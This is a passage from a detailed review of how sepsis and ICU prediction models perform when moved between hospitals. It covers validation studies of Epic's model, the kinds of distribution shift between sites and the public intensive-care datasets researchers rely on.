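Epic was referring to the validation in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covers 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland.

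The second version uses many small decision trees instead of fixed weights. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3 rather than billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a research definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. Each of the four health systems then adjusted the model on its own past patients before switching it on. Staff saw the new version's alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

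The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they scored.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
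| Score threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A threshold of 37 at Emory corresponds to 14 at Michigan, so hospitals can't copy each other's settings even after local training. The AUROC was again lower at the two sites with more sepsis, both specialist referral centres. In the cases it detected, the model typically gave about two hours' warning at Emory and seven at Michigan.

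Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

Comparing the new AUROCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the progress. The earlier Michigan studies covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new one includes emergency visits. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted no more than about five hours, and most people who go home that quickly are easy to recognise as low-risk. Even the old version reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, so the side-by-side comparison of the old and new versions is a much better measure of how far the model has improved.

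The study is also closer to four temporal validations than to a strict external validation, because the model had been trained on earlier patients at every site. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how the model would do without local training. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for that training. The results are somewhat encouraging for large hospitals but of little use to a small one that lacks the records to adapt the model.

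Live alerts can also influence the labels. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests any such effect was small.

### A silent test with three definitions

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system with nine hospitals, without showing its scores to anyone. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then recorded its scores for 198,494 encounters in 2024.

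The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the CDC uses to track sepsis nationally. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 6.8% did by Medicare's and 5.9% by the CDC's. Medicare's definition counted fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so a larger share of alerts were false under it despite the higher AUROC. A vendor and a hospital that use different definitions can therefore report different accuracy for the same model without either having made a mistake.

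The study also shows how much patients who are easy to classify can raise an AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. When the researchers scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. The overall figures therefore overstate how well the model works in intensive care.

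Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test of whether the model could identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff. Their conclusion that performance did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognised sepsis is therefore too generous, since a lactate order was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in nearly half of the sepsis cases in Kamran's data. Still, 0.75 is far better than the old version's 0.47, even allowing for the different patients and definitions.

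### One score per patient, or every score?

The main results in both studies of the second version count each encounter once. A patient with sepsis counts as caught if any score before the onset was high enough, and some patients have hundreds of scores. Staff, however, see the scores one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the second version's performance both ways for 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when they used each patient's highest score, but the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4% when they counted every score separately.

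When every score is counted, evaluators must decide how soon sepsis has to follow a high score for that score to be correct. At Emory, staff would need to respond to 24 high scores to find one case if sepsis had to begin within four hours, but only seven if it could begin at any time during the stay. However, the longer window lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76, because sepsis several days away is harder to predict. A company could therefore choose the long window to advertise fewer false alerts or the short one to advertise a higher AUROC.

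Researchers can choose which predictions to score and which measures to report. In the sepsis review by Wang and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.025 lower for predictions made twelve hours before onset than for those made six hours before. Only 54.9% of the studies scored the whole stay and reported both how well the model ranked patients and how useful its alerts were. Staff don't know when sepsis will begin, so a result for a fixed number of hours before onset is a poor guide to the alerts they will see.

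Muting repeat alerts can make the workload more manageable. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the share of correct alerts stayed low.

### Two models from other developers

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, did well at hospitals outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency-department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the sites.

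The Summa study is better evidence of transfer than the studies of Epic's second version, but emergency departments are a favourable setting because many of their patients are clearly not septic. Epic's second version also reached 0.90 in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments. The AUPRC at Summa, which takes account of false alerts, was only 0.177 to 0.252. Duke researchers took part in the study, so it was less independent than the Michigan tests of Epic's model.

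A vendor's model for children transferred less well. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that its accuracy at two emergency departments of a large children's health system was well below what the vendor had reported. When a child's score passed the threshold, a nurse saw an alert and the team met briefly to decide whether to treat for sepsis. Sepsis was rare there, with 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits after the alerts began.

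Care nevertheless became faster. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes, and the time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, although the second change was borderline and could be due to chance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be due to chance. The alert and the team meeting were introduced together, so the study cannot show how much the model contributed. A mediocre model that makes staff stop and consider sepsis may help more than an accurate one they ignore.

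Only one study has linked Epic's model to fewer deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe this before-and-after comparison, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version. They treat the result with caution because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis also finds milder cases. Those patients are less likely to die, so the death rate can fall even if treatment has not improved. The same may have happened in the children's hospitals, where recorded sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits after the alerts began.

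## Why does a model that works at one hospital fail at another?

A prediction model relies on the link between what a hospital records about its patients and what later happens to them. Statisticians write X for the recorded inputs, such as age, heart rate and creatinine, and Y for the outcome. A difference between hospitals in X, in Y or in the link between them is called a distribution shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic types.

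| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The risk for patients with given inputs | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Concept shift | The risk for patients with given inputs | The mix of inputs | A new treatment protocol changes how similar patients fare |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | How the outcome shows up in the inputs | A disease is more common but has the same symptoms |
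| Anti-causal feature shift | How the outcome shows up in the inputs | How common the outcome is | A different scanner makes the same disease look different |

Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits a loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different link between inputs and outcome. Suppose a model at Hospital A is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 80% of patients there are younger, its overall error rate is 14%. At Hospital B, only half are younger, so the same error rates for each group would give an overall rate of 20%. But if the model is still wrong about 10% of younger patients there and is now wrong about 40% of older ones, the overall rate is 25%. Of the 11-point increase, 6 points come from the different mix of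 patients and 5 from the changed link between inputs and outcome.

In symbols, let Z_A(x) be the model's average error at Hospital A among patients with inputs x, and Z_B(x) the same at Hospital B. Let E_A and E_B be averages over each hospital's patients. The loss is then

E_B[Z_B] − E_A[Z_A] = (E_B[Z_A] − E_A[Z_A]) + E_B[Z_B − Z_A].

The first term on the right is the 6 points and the second is the 5.

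This calculation shows which kind of shift reduces accuracy, but not what caused the shift. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Investigators notice that the inputs look different and retrain the model, giving more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones. This doesn't help, because the same reading means something different at the second hospital. They should have converted the readings to a common scale. A hospital has to know how its data were produced to choose the right remedy.

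### Different patients

If two hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, a model that has learned the correct risk for every kind of patient will give correct predictions at both, although its AUROC may still fall if the new hospital's patients are harder to rank by risk. In practice, no model has learned every kind of patient equally well. A model trained on few people over 85 has to extrapolate their risk from younger patients, and a hospital with many very old patients will get more of these extrapolated predictions.

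The harder problem arises when the hospitals' patients differ in something the record leaves out. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives genetic changes as an example. Frailty is another. Suppose that among 80-year-olds with the same test results, 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others die. If half of these patients are frail at Hospital A, their average risk of death is 20%. If a tenth are frail at Hospital B, the average is 12%. Frailty has the same effect at both hospitals, but patients with identical records have a different average risk at each. A model trained at Hospital A with no input for frailty will predict 20% at both.

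Admission policies can create links between conditions that do not exist in the wider population. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission for heart failure and uses severe asthma as an input. In a population of 1,000 people, 10% have severe heart failure and 10% have severe asthma, and the two conditions are unrelated. Ten people have both, 90 have only heart failure, 90 have only asthma and 810 have neither. A specialised hospital admits only the 190 who have at least one. Of its 100 patients with asthma, 10 have severe heart failure. All 90 of its patients without asthma have severe heart failure, because the hospital would not have admitted them otherwise. A model trained there will treat asthma as strong protection against heart failure. At a community hospital that also admits milder cases, the link is much weaker, so the model will underestimate the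 risk for patients with asthma.

ICU models are vulnerable to this problem because each ICU selects its patients by rules that depend on how many beds it has and what the hospital's ordinary wards can handle.

### Different treatment

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to the sickest patients, so patients who receive them die more often than patients who don't. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the drugs' effect on blood pressure, which should be much the same everywhere, with their association with death. That association is an example of confounding by treatment. It comes from doctors' decisions about whom to treat, so it can change whenever those decisions do.

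Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 ICU patients and gives a vasopressor to the 100 sickest, of whom 40 die. A model trained there learns to associate the drug with a 40% risk of death. Hospital B has the same mix of patients but starts the drug earlier. It treats its own 100 sickest, of whom 40 also die, and another 200 who are less ill, of whom 20 die. In total, 60 of its 300 treated patients die, or 20%, so the model predicts twice the actual risk for the average treated patient. For simplicity, this example assumes that starting the drug earlier doesn't affect survival.

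Differences in prescribing can also make models fail for slower diseases. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years and uses prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A cautious clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so severe dementia soon follows the prescription. A model trained there will give false alarms at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. Butler and colleagues advise leaving out the prescription and relying on a biomarker that reflects the disease itself, but they add that the prescription may be worth keeping if it reduces accuracy at new sites only slightly.

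That trade-off is difficult in intensive care, where treatments strongly indicate how ill a patient is. A blood pressure of 120 is reassuring in a patient who takes no drugs and worrying in one who needs a large dose of vasopressor to maintain it. A model cannot distinguish these patients without the drug as an input, but including it makes the model's predictions depend on doctors elsewhere using the drug in the same way. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had this weakness because it used antibiotics as an input.

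Treatment also affects outcomes. If one hospital treats a condition better than another, patients with the same recorded data will survive more often there, and a model trained at the other hospital will overestimate their risk. Recalibration can correct this if the better treatment helps all patients about equally. It works less well if only some patients benefit, because the model then also ranks patients by risk incorrectly.

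### Different outcomes under the same name

Hospitals may use the same name for an outcome but count different patients, as in the dispute about when sepsis begins. Official definitions also change. Butler and colleagues note that the move from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3 in 2016 replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, so the two sets of criteria identify different groups of sepsis patients in the same hospital's records. Before COVID-19 got its own diagnosis code in April 2020, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

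A better test can change which label a patient gets, even if the written definition stays the same. Cancer researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. A more sensitive scan finds small secondary tumours that older scans missed, so some patients whom doctors would once have classed as early-stage now count as late-stage. These patients were the sickest of the early group but are healthier than most of the late group. Moving them therefore improves survival in both stages, although nobody's health or treatment has changed.

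Some labels depend on which tests and treatments a hospital gives. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as low blood pressure, or treatment to raise it, together with a blood lactate above 2 mmol/l. (Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen.) A patient whose lactate nobody measures can't clearly meet the second condition, and a hospital that gives vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) freely will have more patients who meet the first. Two ICUs with equally ill patients could therefore report quite different rates of circulatory failure.

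*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trained a model at one eICU hospital and estimated its error at three others. The model predicted abnormal results on blood tests such as troponin, which rises when heart muscle is damaged. Only patients who had a test have a known result, and hospitals differ in whom they test. An evaluation that corrected for differences between the hospitals' patients but not for this selective testing, or the reverse, could misjudge how the model would perform in use. The measured loss of accuracy can therefore be too large or too small, because the tested patients differ from those for whom the hospital wants predictions.

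### Different measuring habits

A doctor's decision to order a test can indicate how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 anaesthesia patients with an anaesthetist's rating of their health. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes the same pattern in cancer care, where doctors test sicker patients more often and frequently order a test because they already suspect a problem.

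A model can pick up this signal without anybody intending it. Suppose 100 of Hospital A's 1,000 ICU patients die. Its doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, and they order one for 80 of the 100 who die and 180 of the 900 who survive.

| Hospital A | Die | Survive | Risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate ordered | 80 | 180 | 80 of 260, or 31% |
| Lactate not ordered | 20 | 720 | 20 of 740, or 3% |

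A model that uses only whether lactate was ordered, and not the result, separates the patients well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Hospital B's patients are equally ill and 10% of them also die, but it measures lactate in everyone on arrival. The model therefore gives all of them a risk of 31%, about three times too high, and its AUROC drops to 0.5 because every patient has the same predicted risk. At a third hospital with equally ill patients, the same mortality and no lactate tests, the model would predict 3% for everybody and underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

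A real model uses many inputs, so the damage is usually smaller, but it is also harder to see. Developers often fill a gap with a typical value or give the model a separate category for "missing", and either can reveal that nobody ordered the test. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, points out that such a model works only where data go missing for the same reasons as in the training data, and that using the model can change those reasons. Once doctors know that a certain test improves the predictions, they may order it for everyone, and then the order no longer shows that they were worried about the patient.

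*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) is the most direct test of how well measuring habits transfer between hospitals. Pike predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, using five increasingly rich sets of inputs. His main comparisons involve three of them. The first contained mainly the latest value of each measurement. The second added trends, extremes and variability over the 48 hours, and the third also included how often and when staff took each measurement. He trained the models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals.

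| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places, but timing and frequency helped only in Boston. Pike's main measure was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. On that measure, the timing inputs made no clear difference across all eICU patients. They made predictions slightly worse when he gave every hospital equal weight, and they helped in only 48% of the hospitals.

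Pike then trained models on eICU and tested them both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. These models did gain from the timing inputs in both settings. They still gained when he cut the training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the Boston one, whereas adding more patients to the Boston training set brought no clear benefit on eICU. So timing does carry information that transfers between hospitals, but a model trained at a single hospital may be unable to separate it from that hospital's routine. Pike suggests that variety in the training data matters more than quantity here. This seems likely, though he acknowledges that the two sources also differ in their patients, treatments and variable definitions, and his design cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having a variety of hospitals.

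He also changed the measurements. Deleting the last 12 hours of data did more harm than deleting the same number of measurements at random, and this extra harm was more than four times as large for the model with timing inputs as for the one without. In a separate test on eICU, deleting half of the measurements removed the benefit of the timing inputs because the model had been tuned to denser data. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the benefit. These experiments are useful because they change the measurements while keeping the patients the same, which never happens when a model moves between real hospitals. However, deleting a reading also removes what it revealed about the patient, and real staff do not skip measurements at random.

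Measuring habits explain only a small part of the total loss in this study. AUROC was 0.058 lower on eICU than in Boston with timing inputs, and still 0.051 lower without them. The true share could be larger because the other inputs may also reflect local habits. A patient's measured variability, for example, depends partly on how often a nurse takes readings.

### Different devices, software and codes

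Two hospitals may use the same name for measurements they obtain differently. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which may be measured in a clinic or self-reported in a questionnaire, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a consciousness score that can vary with who assesses the patient. Pike left this scale out of all his models because MIMIC and eICU code it differently. He also left out ventilation when he moved models to eICU, because he could not define a period on a ventilator the same way in both datasets. A model that needs either input would be hard to move.

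Errors of this kind can be mistaken for the effects of differences between patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues studied a model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmission from 27 inputs. When the model was moved to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. It fell by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up about two-fifths of the new hospital's patients. The two patient populations were so different that the drop could easily have been attributed to those differences.

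The researchers' method searched for the inputs that best explained the loss in performance. It picked out the number of past emergency visits, because both its values and its link to readmission had changed between the hospitals. The researchers took this as a sign that the variable meant something different at each hospital, and the two hospitals had in fact extracted emergency visits from their records in different ways. After the team corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any large subgroup.

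This is one of the few cases in which researchers found a specific cause, fixed it and checked again. The loss was no longer statistically significant after the correction, but some loss could remain, especially since the new hospital had only about 6,500 patients. The correction also dealt with losses from changed inputs, and the paper does not report how much of the 6.1% it recovered. Still, the result supports checking how each variable was extracted before trying anything more sophisticated.

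### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for an incidental reason. In the best-known medical example, published in 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. A network could also identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. Accuracy was lower on images from a system that had supplied no training data.

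Butler and colleagues describe the same problem in photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists often draw a mark beside a lesion that worries them, and a network trained on these photographs may learn to treat the mark as a sign of cancer. The lesion's appearance depends on the disease, which is the same everywhere, but the mark also depends on the doctor's habits, so it predicts cancer better at some clinics than at others. One remedy is to erase the marks from the training photographs with image-editing software. Another is to train on photographs from clinics with different marking habits, so that the marks no longer predict cancer reliably.

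Shortcuts are easy to see in images, because a person can look at the picture and notice the ink. In a table of hospital records, a shortcut might be a lactate order, an antibiotic or a ward code, each of which looks like a reasonable input. Removing everything that could be a shortcut would leave very little. It would also discard useful information, since a test order can reflect a doctor's worry, which is often justified. Butler and colleagues say that unstable links may still help prediction, but that nobody can confirm their value at a new site in advance.

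Pike's results suggest that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the training data as well as on the feature itself. The timing of measurements helped at other hospitals when the model was trained on data from many hospitals, but not when it was trained only on data from Boston.

### Change over time

All these differences can also arise at a single hospital from one year to the next. New drugs change the link between inputs and outcome, an epidemic changes the mix of patients, and a software update can change what a number means. Butler and colleagues warn that a model can become tied to the medical standards of the period when it was trained.

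The network that Jagd's team trained on Boston records from before 2008 did worse on the same hospital's patients from the following eleven years. As Londschien and colleagues note, the hospital switched critical-care record systems in 2008, exactly where the older data end and the newer data begin. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the network did worse because medicine had advanced or because the software had changed.

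Measuring habits seem to have stayed fairly similar after that switch. When Pike trained models on the old system's records and tested them on the new system's, the timing inputs still improved predictions. This fits the idea that these inputs reflect how a particular hospital's staff work, which may differ less before and after a software change than between hospitals.

A model can also change the data later used to test or retrain it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the record shows a high predicted risk and no bad outcome. Anyone who later uses these records to check or retrain the model will see a false alarm, so the model will appear worse the better its alerts work.

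### What a failed transfer can and cannot show

Many papers measure a model's drop in performance at a new hospital and then list likely reasons. Azam and Singh (2025) go further than most in *When Validation Fails*. They trained a model on 7,167 ICU stays from MIMIC-III to predict a patient's average blood pressure from other data in the record, and tested it on 1,060 eICU patients. Their main measure was R², which compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the test group's average for everyone. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

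The 22-input model's R² for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 on eICU. eICU lacked six of those inputs, and the researchers had filled them in with typical Boston values, which might have caused the failure. So they trained another model on only the 16 inputs that both datasets record well, such as age, heart rate, temperature and creatinine. Its R² fell even further, from 0.214 to −0.115. They concluded that missing inputs were not the main problem and that even measurements that hospitals take everywhere relate to blood pressure differently from one hospital to another.

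The first conclusion is reasonable, since the model failed even when no values were filled in. The comparison between the two models is less reliable. The 16-input model had the worse R² on eICU but the smaller typical error, 17.3 mmHg against 18.7, which is possible only if the two tests used different patients. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of blood pressure was about 16.4 mmHg in the 16-input model's test group and 18.5 in the other. When blood pressure varies less, it is harder for a model to do better than predicting the group's average, so the lower R² does not show that removing the six inputs made the model worse.

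The same arithmetic affects the paper's conclusion about laboratory tests. Azam and Singh note that a model without laboratory results had an R² of −0.049 on eICU, better than the 16-input model's −0.115, and conclude that laboratory results capture local patterns that don't transfer. But the published errors imply that the model without laboratory results was tested on a group with the same variation as the test group for the 22-input model, which scored −0.024. Compared with the 22-input model, which is the fairer comparison, removing laboratory results made predictions slightly worse.

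R² can also be negative because every prediction is a few points too high, even if the model has learned the right relationships. An offset of less than 6 mmHg would lower the 16-input model's R² from zero to −0.115. The researchers tried recalibration, but they fitted the correction to Boston patients, whose data provide no information about the average blood pressure in eICU. They also gave more weight to Boston patients who resembled eICU patients, which produced an R² of −0.141. It is unclear whether this helped, because the paper gives the uncorrected result as −0.115 in one place and −0.170 in another.

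The study shows that the model should not be used on eICU patients as it stands, and that a few shared variable names do little to guarantee that a model will work on another dataset. It cannot establish which of its three proposed causes (different input distributions, patients and measurement protocols) was responsible, because all three changed at once. The typical error of the 16-input model rose by only 13%, but the model had explained just a fifth of the variation in Boston, so it had little accuracy to lose.

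Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) looked for causes across many hospitals in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. Their data covered 70,126 eICU stays at 179 hospitals, but only ten hospitals had enough patients for a model of their own. At each of the ten, they trained a logistic regression to predict death from 14 inputs, then tested it at the other nine. Every model was trained on the same number of patients, so sample size can't explain the differences in performance. All ten hospitals belonged to one telehealth programme and stored their data in one format, so differences in software should have been smaller than usual.

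The median change in AUROC was a loss of 0.018, about half the average loss in the review by Rockenschaub's team. The middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. Models from the largest hospital, which had unusually few deaths, lost a median of 0.087. Calibration was worse than ranking: the median calibration slope at a new hospital was 0.85, which means the predicted risks were too extreme.

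To find out why, the researchers first tested whether the distribution of inputs differed between hospitals, and found that it did for every pair. They then ran an algorithm that searches for a network of causal links consistent with the data, and included the hospital as a variable. In the network it found, the hospital was directly linked to age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory tests. The other inputs differed between hospitals only because these did. Region, size and teaching status accounted for some but not all of the differences.

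This narrows down where to look when investigating a failing model, but it does not identify what caused the loss of accuracy. The search explains why inputs differ between hospitals, and an input can differ a great deal without harming the predictions. It also covers only 14 inputs and a few facts about each hospital. eICU does not include staffing, workload or budgets, which could affect both the care patients receive and what gets written down. The data span only 2014 and 2015, so the study provides little evidence about change over time.

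Race was not an input to the models, but it was directly linked to four vital signs, four laboratory tests and whether the patient had come for planned surgery. When a model moved to a new hospital, the share of deaths that it missed typically differed by about 9 percentage points between minority patients and the rest, though which group fared worse varied. These gaps did not follow the changes in AUROC, so a hospital that checks only overall accuracy could overlook them. The researchers treat race as a stand-in for differences in living conditions and care, which the data cannot separate.

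They also found a low correlation between how much two hospitals' data differed and how much accuracy was lost. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that comparing the inputs at two hospitals can help to detect a shift, and these results agree, since every pair differed. But a hospital cannot tell whether the model will work there from how closely its patients resemble those at the training site.

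## Which public intensive-care datasets exist, and what is in them?

Most cross-hospital tests depend on ICU records released by a small number of hospitals. These public datasets are free, but a researcher usually has to take a course on research with human subjects, sign a data use agreement and wait for approval. This is called credentialed access. For some datasets, the contributors must also approve each project.

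Most of the datasets are on PhysioNet, a medical data website run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and online since 1999. PhysioNet's co-founder Roger Mark, quoted in an obituary in the site's *Latest News* (2026), wanted such data open to "essentially the entire world community of research people".

### How MIMIC became the default

MIMIC began in 2003 as a project of MIT, the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess and the medical equipment maker Philips, with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A timeline by InterHop, a French association for open-source health software, describes MIMIC-II, released in 2011, as the first ICU database open to any researcher who had completed ethics training. MIMIC-III followed in 2016. The first dataset covering many hospitals, eICU, came out in 2018, and the first European one, AmsterdamUMCdb, in 2019. For about seven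 years, researchers had few public ICU records from any hospital other than Beth Israel Deaconess.

In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), who maintain the current version, credit the wide use of MIMIC-III to its permissive access rules. MIMIC's early start also helped, because researchers shared their code for extracting patients and outcomes, which made each new study easier. Later datasets copied the design. Li, Zeng and Yu (2020) built their *Paediatric Intensive Care database* (PIC) on MIMIC-III's table structure so that people who knew one could use the other, and a Brazilian team copied both the design and the name. These reasons for MIMIC's popularity are unrelated to whether Beth Israel Deaconess is a typical hospital.

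MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and has over 60,000 ICU admissions, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022, with 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people. The two overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a team that trains a model on all of MIMIC-III and tests it on all of MIMIC-IV will reuse some of the training patients in the test. Londschien and colleagues avoided this by using only the 34,154 MIMIC-III stays from before the hospital changed its record system.

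MIMIC-IV has two main parts. One comes from the hospital-wide record and contains laboratory tests, cultures, prescriptions and billing codes. The other comes from the ICU's own software and contains charted vital signs, fluids, drugs and procedures. Separate releases add doctors' notes, emergency-department observations and chest X-rays for many of the same patients, so MIMIC covers more kinds of data than is usual for such datasets. The data are uncleaned, so implausible values remain.

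Results can depend on which version a team used. Version 2.0 added deaths from state records, and the number of ICU patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Version 3.0, released in July 2024, added patients from 2020 to 2022 but accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests. A program written for the previous version could have missed those tests or confused them with others. Version 3.1 restored the old codes three months later.

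### The datasets side by side

The ICU stay counts in the table come from each dataset's own documentation where possible. The counts for AmsterdamUMCdb, the Northwestern ICU database (NWICU), PIC and the Zigong database come from Londschien and colleagues, whose numbers for other datasets are sometimes slightly lower than the official ones.

| Dataset | Hospitals | Years | ICU stays | Notable gap | Access |
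| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | One in Boston | 2001–2012 | Over 60,000 | Overlaps with MIMIC-IV | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV | The same one | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | Admission year known only within a three-year band | Credentialed |
| eICU | 208 across the US | 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 | Some units lack whole types of data | Credentialed |
| NWICU | 12 around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | Sparse measurements | Credentialed |
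| AmsterdamUMCdb | One in Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | No patients after 2016 | Separate application |
| HiRID | One in Bern | 2008–2016 | Almost 34,000 | Repeat stays not linked | Credentialed, plus project approval |
| SICdb | One in Salzburg | 2013–2021 | Over 27,000 | Few internal-medicine patients | Credentialed, plus project approval |
| PIC (children) | One in Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | No minute-by-minute monitoring outside surgery | Credentialed |
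| Zigong | One in Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | Only patients with suspected infection | Credentialed |
| Zhejiang adult database | One in Zhejiang, China | 2012–2022 | 8,180 hospital admissions | No calendar dates | Credentialed |
| SafeICU (children) | One in New Delhi | 2015–2024 | 984 in its first study | Only eight beds | Described as open access |
| MIMIC-BR | One in Brazil | Three years between 2015 and 2025 | 37,978 hospital visits | Only 46 recorded deaths | Credentialed, plus project approval |

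Londschien and colleagues report that eICU covers 207 hospitals in 2015 and 2016, but Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), who released the data as the *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report 208 hospitals and the years 2014 to 2015. The 2019 figures are more likely to be right, because Pollard, Johnson and colleagues chose the patients by year of discharge.

### The American datasets

eICU is a sample from the archive of a Philips telehealth service in which remote staff help to monitor ICU patients. It covers 335 units and about 139,000 patients. Because eICU includes many hospitals, researchers can train a model on some and test it on others without changing the data format. But the hospitals all subscribed to the same service, so their ICUs are not a random sample of American ICUs.

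The eICU archive received each type of data through a separate software connection, and some units lacked one or more of these connections. A patient with no laboratory results may have had no tests, or may have had many in a hospital whose laboratory was not connected. A model that treats a missing test as a sign that doctors were not worried will be wrong about the second group.

PhysioNet still offers the 2019 version of eICU, although Philips' *eICU Research Institute* describes a newer dataset with patients from 2020 and 2021. A test on the PhysioNet version shows how a model would have done on patients admitted more than ten years ago.

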